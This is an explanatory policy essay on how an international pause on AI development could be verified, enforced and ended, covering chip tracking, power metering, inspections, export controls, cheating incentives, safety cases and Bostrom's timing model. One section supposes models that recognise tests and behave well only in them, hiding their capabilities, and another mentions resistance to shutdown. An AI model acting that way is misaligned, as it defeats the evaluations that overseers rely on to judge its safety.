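A ban on public launches is fairly easy to police, because a company that sells access to a model has to tell customers that it exists, and anyone can check whether its weights are available for download. Training and internal use are much harder to detect, because a company can train a model, or use a finished one in its own research, without telling anyone outside. Someone who has stolen a model's weights also has good reason to keep the theft secret.

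Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which tells them whether it is making reactor fuel or weapons material. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from forbidden computing. A training run also produces nothing like the seismic waves from a nuclear test. Most proposals therefore start by tracking the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into checking that known data centres do what their owners declare and checking that nobody has a hidden one.

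| Means | What it can show | Readiness | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Could start soon | Smuggled chips never enter it |
| Location check | Roughly where a running chip is | Early prototype | It can't locate chips in transit or storage |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use | It misses small or disguised sites |
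| Power metering | Whether a known site is training a model | Tests on single chips and simulated sites | Other work can look like training |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present | In use | Owners can stage equipment |
| Training records | Whether a declared run happened as described | Research | It doesn't cover undeclared runs |
| Mechanisms in chips | How much computing a chip has done | Years of development | Older chips lack them |

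### Registers and location checks

A chip register would record every AI chip's serial number, owner and location, and the owner would update it with each sale. Much of the information already exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is still far more than the number needed to train a frontier model, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts at 10,000 to 100,000.

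Someone also has to check that the chips are where the register says they are. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that American officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips has gone missing, a random request for *n* chips will include at least one of them with probability

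1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 per cent of an owner's chips are missing, officials who request 60 chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing, whether the owner has 5,000 chips or 500,000. If only 1 per cent are missing, they would need to request about 300 for the same chance. They would also have to examine the chips they receive, because an owner could put a missing chip's serial number on a different one.

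A cheaper way to check a chip's location is for a trusted server to send it a coded question and time the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time can't be more than 150 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that adapting the chips' software would cost less than $1 million and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing its own version. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. The timing method works only when a chip is connected and running, and someone who takes over a server can falsify its measurements.

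### Satellites and power meters

Large data centres are easy to spot mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

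For comparison, the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The times below assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Visible from above? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match GPT-4's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, unless disguised | 7 hours | 6 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, unless disguised | 3 days | 2 months |
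| 1,000 | 1 MW | Poorly | 1 month | 19 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 10 months | 16 years |

Satellites can find most undisguised sites large enough to train a model like GPT-4 in a few months. But a site with 1,000 chips could break the draft's limit in a month and would probably escape notice. As training methods improve, even smaller sites will be enough. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

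A government that wanted to hide a large site would also disguise it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but that the chips need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult under water. An ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier to run and hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how developers can also split a training run across several sites or among many volunteers' computers. Each site then draws less power and attracts less attention.

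Power readings can also show what a known data centre is doing. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Serving users produces a more irregular pattern. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on a single Nvidia chip and used a classifier to distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before.

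An inspector would more likely have one meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated that case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When the operator didn't disguise the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. When they combined a whole day's readings, they cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the best disguise they found. In small-scale training, that disguise roughly doubled the computing an operator needed, and more than tripled it in the worst case.

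These results are promising for monitoring sites that inspectors already know about, but Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real data centre. Their method detects the rhythm of training, not the training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would cause false alarms. It would not help much in enforcing a ban on deployment, since running a forbidden model can look the same as running a permitted one. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small sites could together run as much AI as one large data centre without any being big enough to detect.

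### Inspections and informants

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and check that the machines work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates inspection as ready to use now, unlike most other ways to verify a treaty. The main limit is staff, because inspectors can't be at every site all the time.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved filling a facility with non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, while the real servers had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the inspected company submit its representatives'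 credentials beforehand, and that inspectors check these on arrival and test whether the equipment runs.

A worse weakness of inspecting only declared sites is that it can miss undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on such inspections in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country, including satellite images and informants' reports.

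Informants may be especially useful for detecting AI violations because a large training run needs many skilled people. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start all three with little new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work in a country that can punish an informant's family, or in a small project whose staff all believe in it.

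### Training records and mechanisms built into chips

A developer could keep a record of each training run for inspectors to check later. It would save copies of the weights at regular intervals and note the data used in between. An inspector could then rerun the training from one saved copy and check whether the result matched the next. A developer that had secretly trained on other data, or for longer, would have trouble producing a consistent record.

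The developer won't want to hand its weights to a rival government's inspectors, so the rerun would need a computer that both sides trust. The methods are still at the research stage, and Baker and colleagues list detecting faked records among the unsolved problems. Even a perfect record covers only the runs the developer declares. Inspectors would have to compare the declared total with the computing the developer's chips could have done, which again requires knowing about all the chips.

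AI chips could count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. A stronger design would put a separate security processor in a sealed case with each AI chip. The processor would record what the chip did, enforce agreed limits and erase its own secret keys if someone opened the case. Other designs require a digital licence that must be renewed periodically, and they slow or stop the chip when the licence expires.

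Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary chip features, then another four years to get them into enough data centres. Older chips would have to be replaced or monitored another way. Governments may also refuse to buy chips that a foreign power can switch off. Until the technology is ready, Scher and colleagues' draft would require owners to turn off any chips that inspectors can't verify. This is reliable, but it also means giving up the chips' legitimate uses.

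None of these methods works against stolen or secretly kept weights. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and that training normally leaves many copies on different machines. Even a government that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. A few chips can run a model that took thousands to train, so he concludes that governments can't count on containing very dangerous models and should prevent their training.

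### Supplier controls

Countries that make a scarce ingredient can also refuse to sell it. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The group keeps one list of goods made for nuclear use and another of goods that also have ordinary uses, such as precision machine tools. Members generally sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear work. They also tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer can't just go to another member.

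The group's rules aren't legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. Members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a change, but they have still made political exceptions. In 2008 they exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Technology also spread through suppliers outside the group. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of companies that included a factory in Malaysia.

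AI chips are in some ways easier to control. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and its controls also cover chipmaking equipment. Ansari cites a judgment that the controls have mostly succeeded in limiting the spread of the best chips, although some reach China through other countries.

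Enforcement is weaker after a sale. Nvidia sells chips through server makers, distributors and many small resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald explain that the company is generally not liable for what a reseller does unless it knows of the plan. American law applies to foreign resellers, but prosecutors have to find them and get them extradited. Unlike uranium enrichment equipment, chips can also be rented and used over the internet, so customers don't have to import them.

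The two systems also serve different purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons, so they could work together in the suppliers' group, which China joined in 2004. American chip controls are aimed at China. They may slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually weaken the controls. A moratorium would probably need something closer to the nuclear arrangement, with the United States and China both restricting sales to everyone outside the agreement.

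### The incentive to cheat

Suppose two countries each decide whether to pause AI development or advance. In each pair of numbers below, the first shows how well country A does and the second shows how well country B does. The numbers are invented, but their ranking follows the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

| | B pauses | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
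| **A advances** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If country B pauses, country A gets 8 by advancing and 6 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 3 by advancing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 3 when they could have had 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff of 0 for pausing alone reflects a fear of domination. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), governments judge their security by how far ahead of their rival they are, so a country that pauses alone loses security even if its own capability stays the same.

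Now suppose the two have agreed to pause, and that inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a secret advance in time. If they do, the other country resumes its own programme, so the cheat gets 3 instead of 8. It also pays a penalty *F* and loses any side benefit *b*, such as access to foreign chips or shared safety research, that the agreement gives to members. Keeping the agreement is the better choice when

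6 + *b* ≥ (1 − *q*)(8 + *b*) + *q*(3 − *F*)

which simplifies to *q* ≥ 2/(5 + *F* + *b*).

| Penalty | Side benefit | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 18% |

Side benefits deter cheating as much as penalties of the same size, because a cheat who gets caught loses them. They also give countries a reason to join. The detection rates needed are much lower than those Kimpson and colleagues reported for known sites, which suggests imperfect monitoring could be enough. But a cheat would choose a hidden site, where the chance of detection may be far lower.

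Violations must also be detected in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that a breakout detected too late can't be undone. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need only three days to exceed the draft treaty's limit, though building a model as dangerous as governments fear would probably take much longer.

Even good detection does not remove the need for trust. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and no penalties, A should keep the agreement only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that B will. Otherwise the risk of pausing alone is too great. If the chance of detection rises to 80 per cent, A needs to be only 23 per cent sure. Better monitoring discourages an honest country's rival from cheating and reduces the harm from trusting that rival wrongly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that verification makes it harder for a cheat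 to build a large lead, which lowers the cheat's payoff of 8.

The table changes more fundamentally if leaders think that winning the race could destroy their own country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for this by letting the losses from a race exceed the benefits of winning. If advancing alone has more than a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves A with nothing, its expected payoff falls from 8 to below 6, and A prefers to pause as long as B does. If A's leaders consider the disaster much worse than being dominated and score it at −20, a chance of just over 7 per cent is enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which uses other payoffs, both sides do better if both are cautious than if both are reckless once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent, although the reckless choice still has the higher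 payoff in each round.

Penalties are easiest to impose on companies, which governments can fine or shut out of their markets. Against another state, a government can impose trade sanctions, cut off chip supplies, resume development or, in extreme cases, use military force. A threat to resume development is believable because the country making it would gain from doing so, but resuming would end the pause. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is much less believable. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to stop their own programmes would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement, but nobody has tested this.

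### How long one country's ban can matter

A country that acts alone can keep a new capability off the world market only until someone elsewhere matches it. The delay is the length of the ban or the time the nearest rival outside its reach needs to catch up, whichever is shorter.

Open-weight models give a useful estimate of *L* because no government can recall them. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

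| Length of ban | Delay if rivals are 4 months behind | Delay if rivals are 7 months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 days | 18 days | 18 days |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 7 months |

A three-month wait, like the longest one Amodei has proposed, would therefore take effect almost anywhere in this range. Extending it to a year might add only one to four months of protection worldwide, while the country's own companies would lose nine more months of sales. The extra months could still be worthwhile if they gave hospitals and banks time to repair software that a new model could attack.

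Open models may lag behind the frontier by more than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because some developers train their models for those tests. For cyber tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. British and American government testers found the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 well behind leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

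A ban could also lengthen the lag, because rivals can't distill a model that nobody outside the company can access. But if the ban covers only one company, *L* is its closest competitor's lag, which may be much shorter. When the US government used its June export-control letter against Anthropic, OpenAI could still offer its own models.

### Whether a ban moves the work elsewhere

Opponents of national bans argue that the research would continue in places with weaker safeguards. Kimi K3 illustrates their concern because its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks on software in the same government tests. If a ban on a well-protected American model sent its users to a model like Kimi K3, misuse could increase even though the substitute was less capable.

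Supporters can reply that few organisations have enough chips to take over frontier training. Most AI chips are in American data centres, so an American law that covered every company and every rented chip would reach most of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who moved abroad would have to find tens of thousands of chips there, and American officials could refuse to license new chip exports to companies that took on the banned work.

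This reply is stronger against new developers than existing ones. The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China are only about 6 per cent of the world total, but they are at least eleven times as many as Barnett thinks one frontier training run needs. Chinese companies could benefit from an American ban even if no work moved to China, because they could continue their existing work, though a shortage of chips would slow them.

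The reply also doesn't apply to using models that already exist. A company that lost access to a banned model could run an open-weight substitute on a handful of chips. Spreading a training run over many small sites could also let more developers take part. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones. The developers also still have to get chips, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful even if training no longer takes place in one building.

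## When a pause should end

A pause needs a rule for ending it, and that rule determines who has to justify extending or ending it. If a pause ends on a set date, people who want more time have to win support for an extension. If it ends when a developer passes a test, the developer has to provide the evidence.

### Four exit rules

| Exit rule | Who has to make the case | How it tends to fail | Earlier case |
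| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | Whoever wants more time | It lapses before the work is done | The American nuclear test pledge of 1958 |
| Fixed date with renewal | Whoever wants more time, again at each renewal | A vote fails, or renewal becomes routine | The bird flu pause of 2012 |
| Test | Whoever wants to resume | Nobody can pass, so the pause becomes permanent | The 737 MAX, where the test worked |
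| Decision by a named body | Whoever wants the body to act | The body never gets round to deciding | The US funding pauses on virus research |

A fixed end date is the easiest rule to follow, but the pause then ends whether or not the work is finished. The American pledge not to test nuclear weapons expired at the end of 1959, while negotiators were still arguing over how to detect underground explosions, and the informal pause that followed collapsed in 1961. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). For now, the company can start using a new model in the research on day 15 even if staff have learned little about it.

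Renewal lets people correct an end date that turns out to be too early. Influenza researchers did this in 2012, but they set no new end date when they extended their 60-day pause, which lasted a year. A pause that Congress must vote to renew could more easily end too soon. It might lapse because of a dispute over something else, even if most members still wanted it.

Regulators ended the grounding of the 737 MAX after checking that Boeing had fixed known faults. In June 2026, officials set a similar condition for Claude Fable 5, saying it could return once Anthropic had fixed the reported bypass. *AI #173*, a newsletter post from that month, called this impossible, arguing that nobody can separate defensive from offensive programming skill so finely and that a real fix would therefore remove much of the model's ability to write code. The government lifted the ban anyway, after Anthropic had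 trained a new classifier. If a condition for ending a ban can't be met, officials can either keep the ban forever or accept something less.

A named body can fail to make the decision that would end a pause. The 2014 funding pause on virus research lasted three years, and the 2025 suspension outlasted the policy that should have ended it. *Handmaidens of the Legislature* finds that American agencies also routinely take years, even decades, to issue regulations under powers Congress has given them.

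Congress can give an agency a deadline. *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978), written for ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, concludes that firm deadlines reduce delay, but that Congress seldom knows enough about a new programme to pick the right one. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) describes proposals to enforce deadlines with court orders or "hammer" provisions, which put a fallback rule into force if the agency is late. For an AI pause, the fallback might be that the pause lapses for a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw, but continues for an open-weight one.

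The body that decides when a pause ends can also be a company. Anthropic will start pre-training its next model when it is satisfied with its own progress on safety, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic also decides what "satisfied" means. A better arrangement would require an outside body to decide by a set date whether a published test has been met, and to give its reasons.

### What could count as proof

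The simplest proof is that a model is too weak to do serious harm. A developer tests the model's ability to attack computer networks, for example, and shows that it falls below an agreed threshold. This requires a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI has published its models' scores on perplexity, the measure of text prediction it favours. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") reports that the scores come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

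Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards work. Testers can try to get past its filters, steal its weights or stop it from shutting down. No single test result is enough, so the developer needs a safety case that connects the results. The main claim might be that the model won't help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but its safeguards keep users from getting it. Either argument would need test results and reasons to think they apply to real use. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step in the argument.

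OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour. But the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and thinks they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. A law that required an aviation-grade safety case today might therefore amount to an indefinite ban.

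Tests also reveal less when a model can recognise them. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model has a dangerous flaw, and testing has a chance *d* of finding the flaw if it exists. If the model passes, the probability that it is flawed falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* at 20 per cent and *d* at 50 per cent, a pass lowers the probability to 11 per cent. If the model recognises four out of five tests and behaves well in those, *d* drops to 10 per cent, and the same clean record lowers the probability only to 18 per cent.

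Some evidence is more reliable than the rest. A model that behaves well only in tests can hide what it would do and how capable it is, but it has less influence over whether a thief could copy its weights from the company's computers. Testers can also study how the model behaves in ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. But the company would have to use the model internally, which a strict pause would forbid.

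### Waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Development is hard to undo, but land left alone can still be developed later. If people will later know more about what the land is worth, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

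Publishing a model's weights is a commitment of this kind. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and publishing it is worth $100 million if it is safe but costs $300 million if it is flawed. The expected value of publishing today is $80 million minus $60 million, or $20 million, so publication looks worthwhile. But if a delay that costs $5 million would reveal whether the model is flawed, the developer could publish only if it is safe, and the expected value would rise to $75 million.

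Waiting has almost no advantage for a hosted model. If the developer could withdraw a flawed model after $40 million of damage, launching today would have an expected value of $72 million, $3 million less than waiting.

The argument depends on how people learn. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. This is only partly true of AI. Researchers can study a finished model before its launch, but some flaws may show up only when millions of people use it, and others only in more capable models.

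People who want a complete stop also face this difficulty. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei to be proposing a speed of about 50, whereas he thinks the driver needs to stop. But the driver can't safely continue until the fog lifts, and during a halt it will lift only if researchers can learn what they need without building stronger models.

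The value of waiting can also be an argument against regulation. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that governments should often wait to see where a new technology causes problems before they write rules. Rinehart is right that a bad law can be hard to remove, but Congress can still repeal it, whereas nobody can recall published weights. His argument is therefore stronger against permanent rules than against a short pause. The OECD's account adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. For example, a start-up that goes bankrupt during a pause won't come back when it ends.

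*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that adopts a promising technology while still learning about its dangers. In the model, the best path is gradual and convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The published version adds that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because a more productive technology does more harm when people misuse it.

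In this model, companies adopt AI too quickly when they don't bear all the damage it causes. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that the best remedy may be a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. This supports ending a pause in stages, starting with low-risk uses, more than it supports a total halt.

### How long a wait pays for itself

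Suppose a finished model has a probability *p* of a serious flaw, and further testing has a chance *d* of finding it. Finding the flaw would avoid a loss *L*, and each month of delay costs the public a benefit *B*. A wait of *T* months pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *B* × *T*

Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw, and a pause has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Finding the flaw would avoid a loss of $300 billion, but each month of delay gives up $1 billion in benefits. The expected saving from the pause is 0.02 × 0.5 × $300 billion = $3 billion, which exceeds the lost benefits if the pause is shorter than three months. These figures are invented, and changing just one of them can give a very different answer.

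| Change | Break-even wait |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3 months |
| Flaw probability of 0.5% | About 3 weeks |
| Chance of detection of 10% | 18 days |
| Avoidable loss of $3 trillion | 30 months |
| Benefit of $5 billion a month | 18 days |
| Benefit of $200 million a month | 15 months |

The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants would be worthwhile under the first set of figures but far too long under three of the others. As in the earlier example, a model that recognises tests can reduce the chance of detection from 50 to 10 per cent. Waiting then achieves less, although the model is no safer. The company would do better to improve its tests or keep the model off the market than to run the old tests for longer.

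The formula compares a wait with no wait, and the best length is usually shorter than the break-even point. Suppose each month of testing has a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw if earlier months missed it. With the same 2 per cent probability and $300 billion loss, the first month saves an expected $3 billion, the second $1.5 billion and the third $0.75 billion. The third month costs $1 billion, so the company should stop after two. A five-month wait would still be slightly better than none, but its last three months would cost more than they saved.

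*B* and *L* are easy to get wrong. *B* should measure what the public gains over the models it already has, which may be much less than the company's sales. *L* should exclude any damage that would happen anyway because a rival released a similar model. If the possible loss is human extinction, no dollar figure for *L* is convincing, so the answer depends almost entirely on *p*, and experts disagree enormously about *p*.

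### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the costs of delay in years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone would lengthen the average life as long as

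(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

The choice changes if safety work reduces the risk over time. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety work cuts the risk by a fraction *g* each year, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to launch is

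*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If safety work is fast, it finishes early. If it is slow, waiting may reduce the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If its pace is in between, people would launch the AI with a 3.4 per cent risk that it kills everyone.

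Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends developing it quickly and pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He also thinks it is better to end the pause based on test results than on any fixed date. In his model, the chance of failing a test equals the system's risk of catastrophe. If its risk stayed the same, a system with a 20 per cent risk would pass three tests in a row about half the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk about 73 per cent of the time. Such tests can reveal a very high risk but can't reliably distinguish 10 per cent from 20 per cent.

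The results depend heavily on leaving out future generations. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if they count, even a very long delay can be right when it lowers the risk of extinction. In a reply on the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly supporting a rush, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The formula can also support a long halt if the risk is high and falls slowly, as the 9.4 years in the table show, so anyone who uses it to argue for speed has to defend the estimates that go into it.

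### Whether a pause ends in a jump

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. One is that chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody may train a large model. When the pause ends, developers use all the improvements at once, and AI advances more suddenly than it would have without a pause. People would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between. In an extreme case, the pause might last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, and by then no government could control it.

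The argument assumes that progress continues during the pause, that developers can quickly use what has accumulated, and that a sudden advance is more dangerous than a steady one that reaches the same point.

Epoch AI estimates that better training methods make a fixed set of chips about three times as effective each year, which supports the first premise. At that rate, effectiveness would rise by about 25 per cent during a 75-day wait and by a factor of about 3.5 billion over the 20 years proposed in *A Narrow Path*, though the trend is unlikely to last that long. The jump is therefore a minor objection to the waiting period that Amodei wants, but a serious one to a long ban on training that lets research continue.

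Progress would probably slow during a long ban, because researchers discover and check many improvements by training large models. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also restricts research, partly for this reason. Chip production would probably slow too, since manufacturers would have less reason to expand if they believed the ban would last. They might not slow down if they knew it would end in a year, and with a fixed date, companies would also know when to have their chips ready.

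Unused capacity has allowed rapid progress in AI before. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT came out in 2022, mostly for video games. The same kind of chip could train AI models, and the factories could easily change what they produced. Today most of the relevant chips are already used for AI. During a training pause, companies could use them to answer customers' requests. Moving them back to training would interrupt those services, which might slow a jump in AI progress after the pause but wouldn't prevent it.

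Even if developers made the full jump when a pause ended, they would get only about as far as they would have without it, and safety researchers would have had extra time. The remaining danger is that the jump would be sudden, which governments could reduce by lifting the limits in steps. If a treaty capped training at 10^24 FLOP and then tripled the cap every six months, after 18 months the cap would be 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4. Officials could stop raising it if a new model failed its tests. But the parties would have to keep inspecting one another throughout, while each was impatient to get ahead.

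### Who loses from delay and who should decide

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could eventually prevent many such deaths. At that rate, nearly 13 million people would die during a 75-day pause. Blaming the pause for all of these deaths would be wrong because it assumes that AI would have prevented every one and that the pause would delay cures by exactly 75 days. New treatments also need trials and factories, which may delay them for longer than the pause does.

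Bostrom reasons that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose from a risky one and may not live to benefit from a late one. Healthy young people have more time to wait. He adds that families complicate this, since grandparents care about their grandchildren's future and the young care about ageing parents. Beliefs about the danger affect which date people prefer at least as much as age does. Häggström, for example, is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

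These differences make it hard to trust any one group with the decision. Company leaders would gain profit and fame from a successful launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity. Officials may instead wait too long. Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are always healthy and comfortable, they may keep choosing to wait until a short pause becomes a permanent ban.

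OpenAI says society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify what role governments would have. Dividing the decision between experts and politicians would help. Independent experts can judge whether a developer has passed a test, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Elected politicians could set the acceptable level of risk beforehand, after hearing from patients, workers and others with something to lose. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who reviewed recombinant DNA research in 1976 took only a few months to reach a sensible recommendation on a subject new to them.

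People in other countries would still have no vote. If Washington ended a pause and an American company then published a model's weights, other governments could not delay the release for their own citizens as they had delayed the 737 MAX's return to service.
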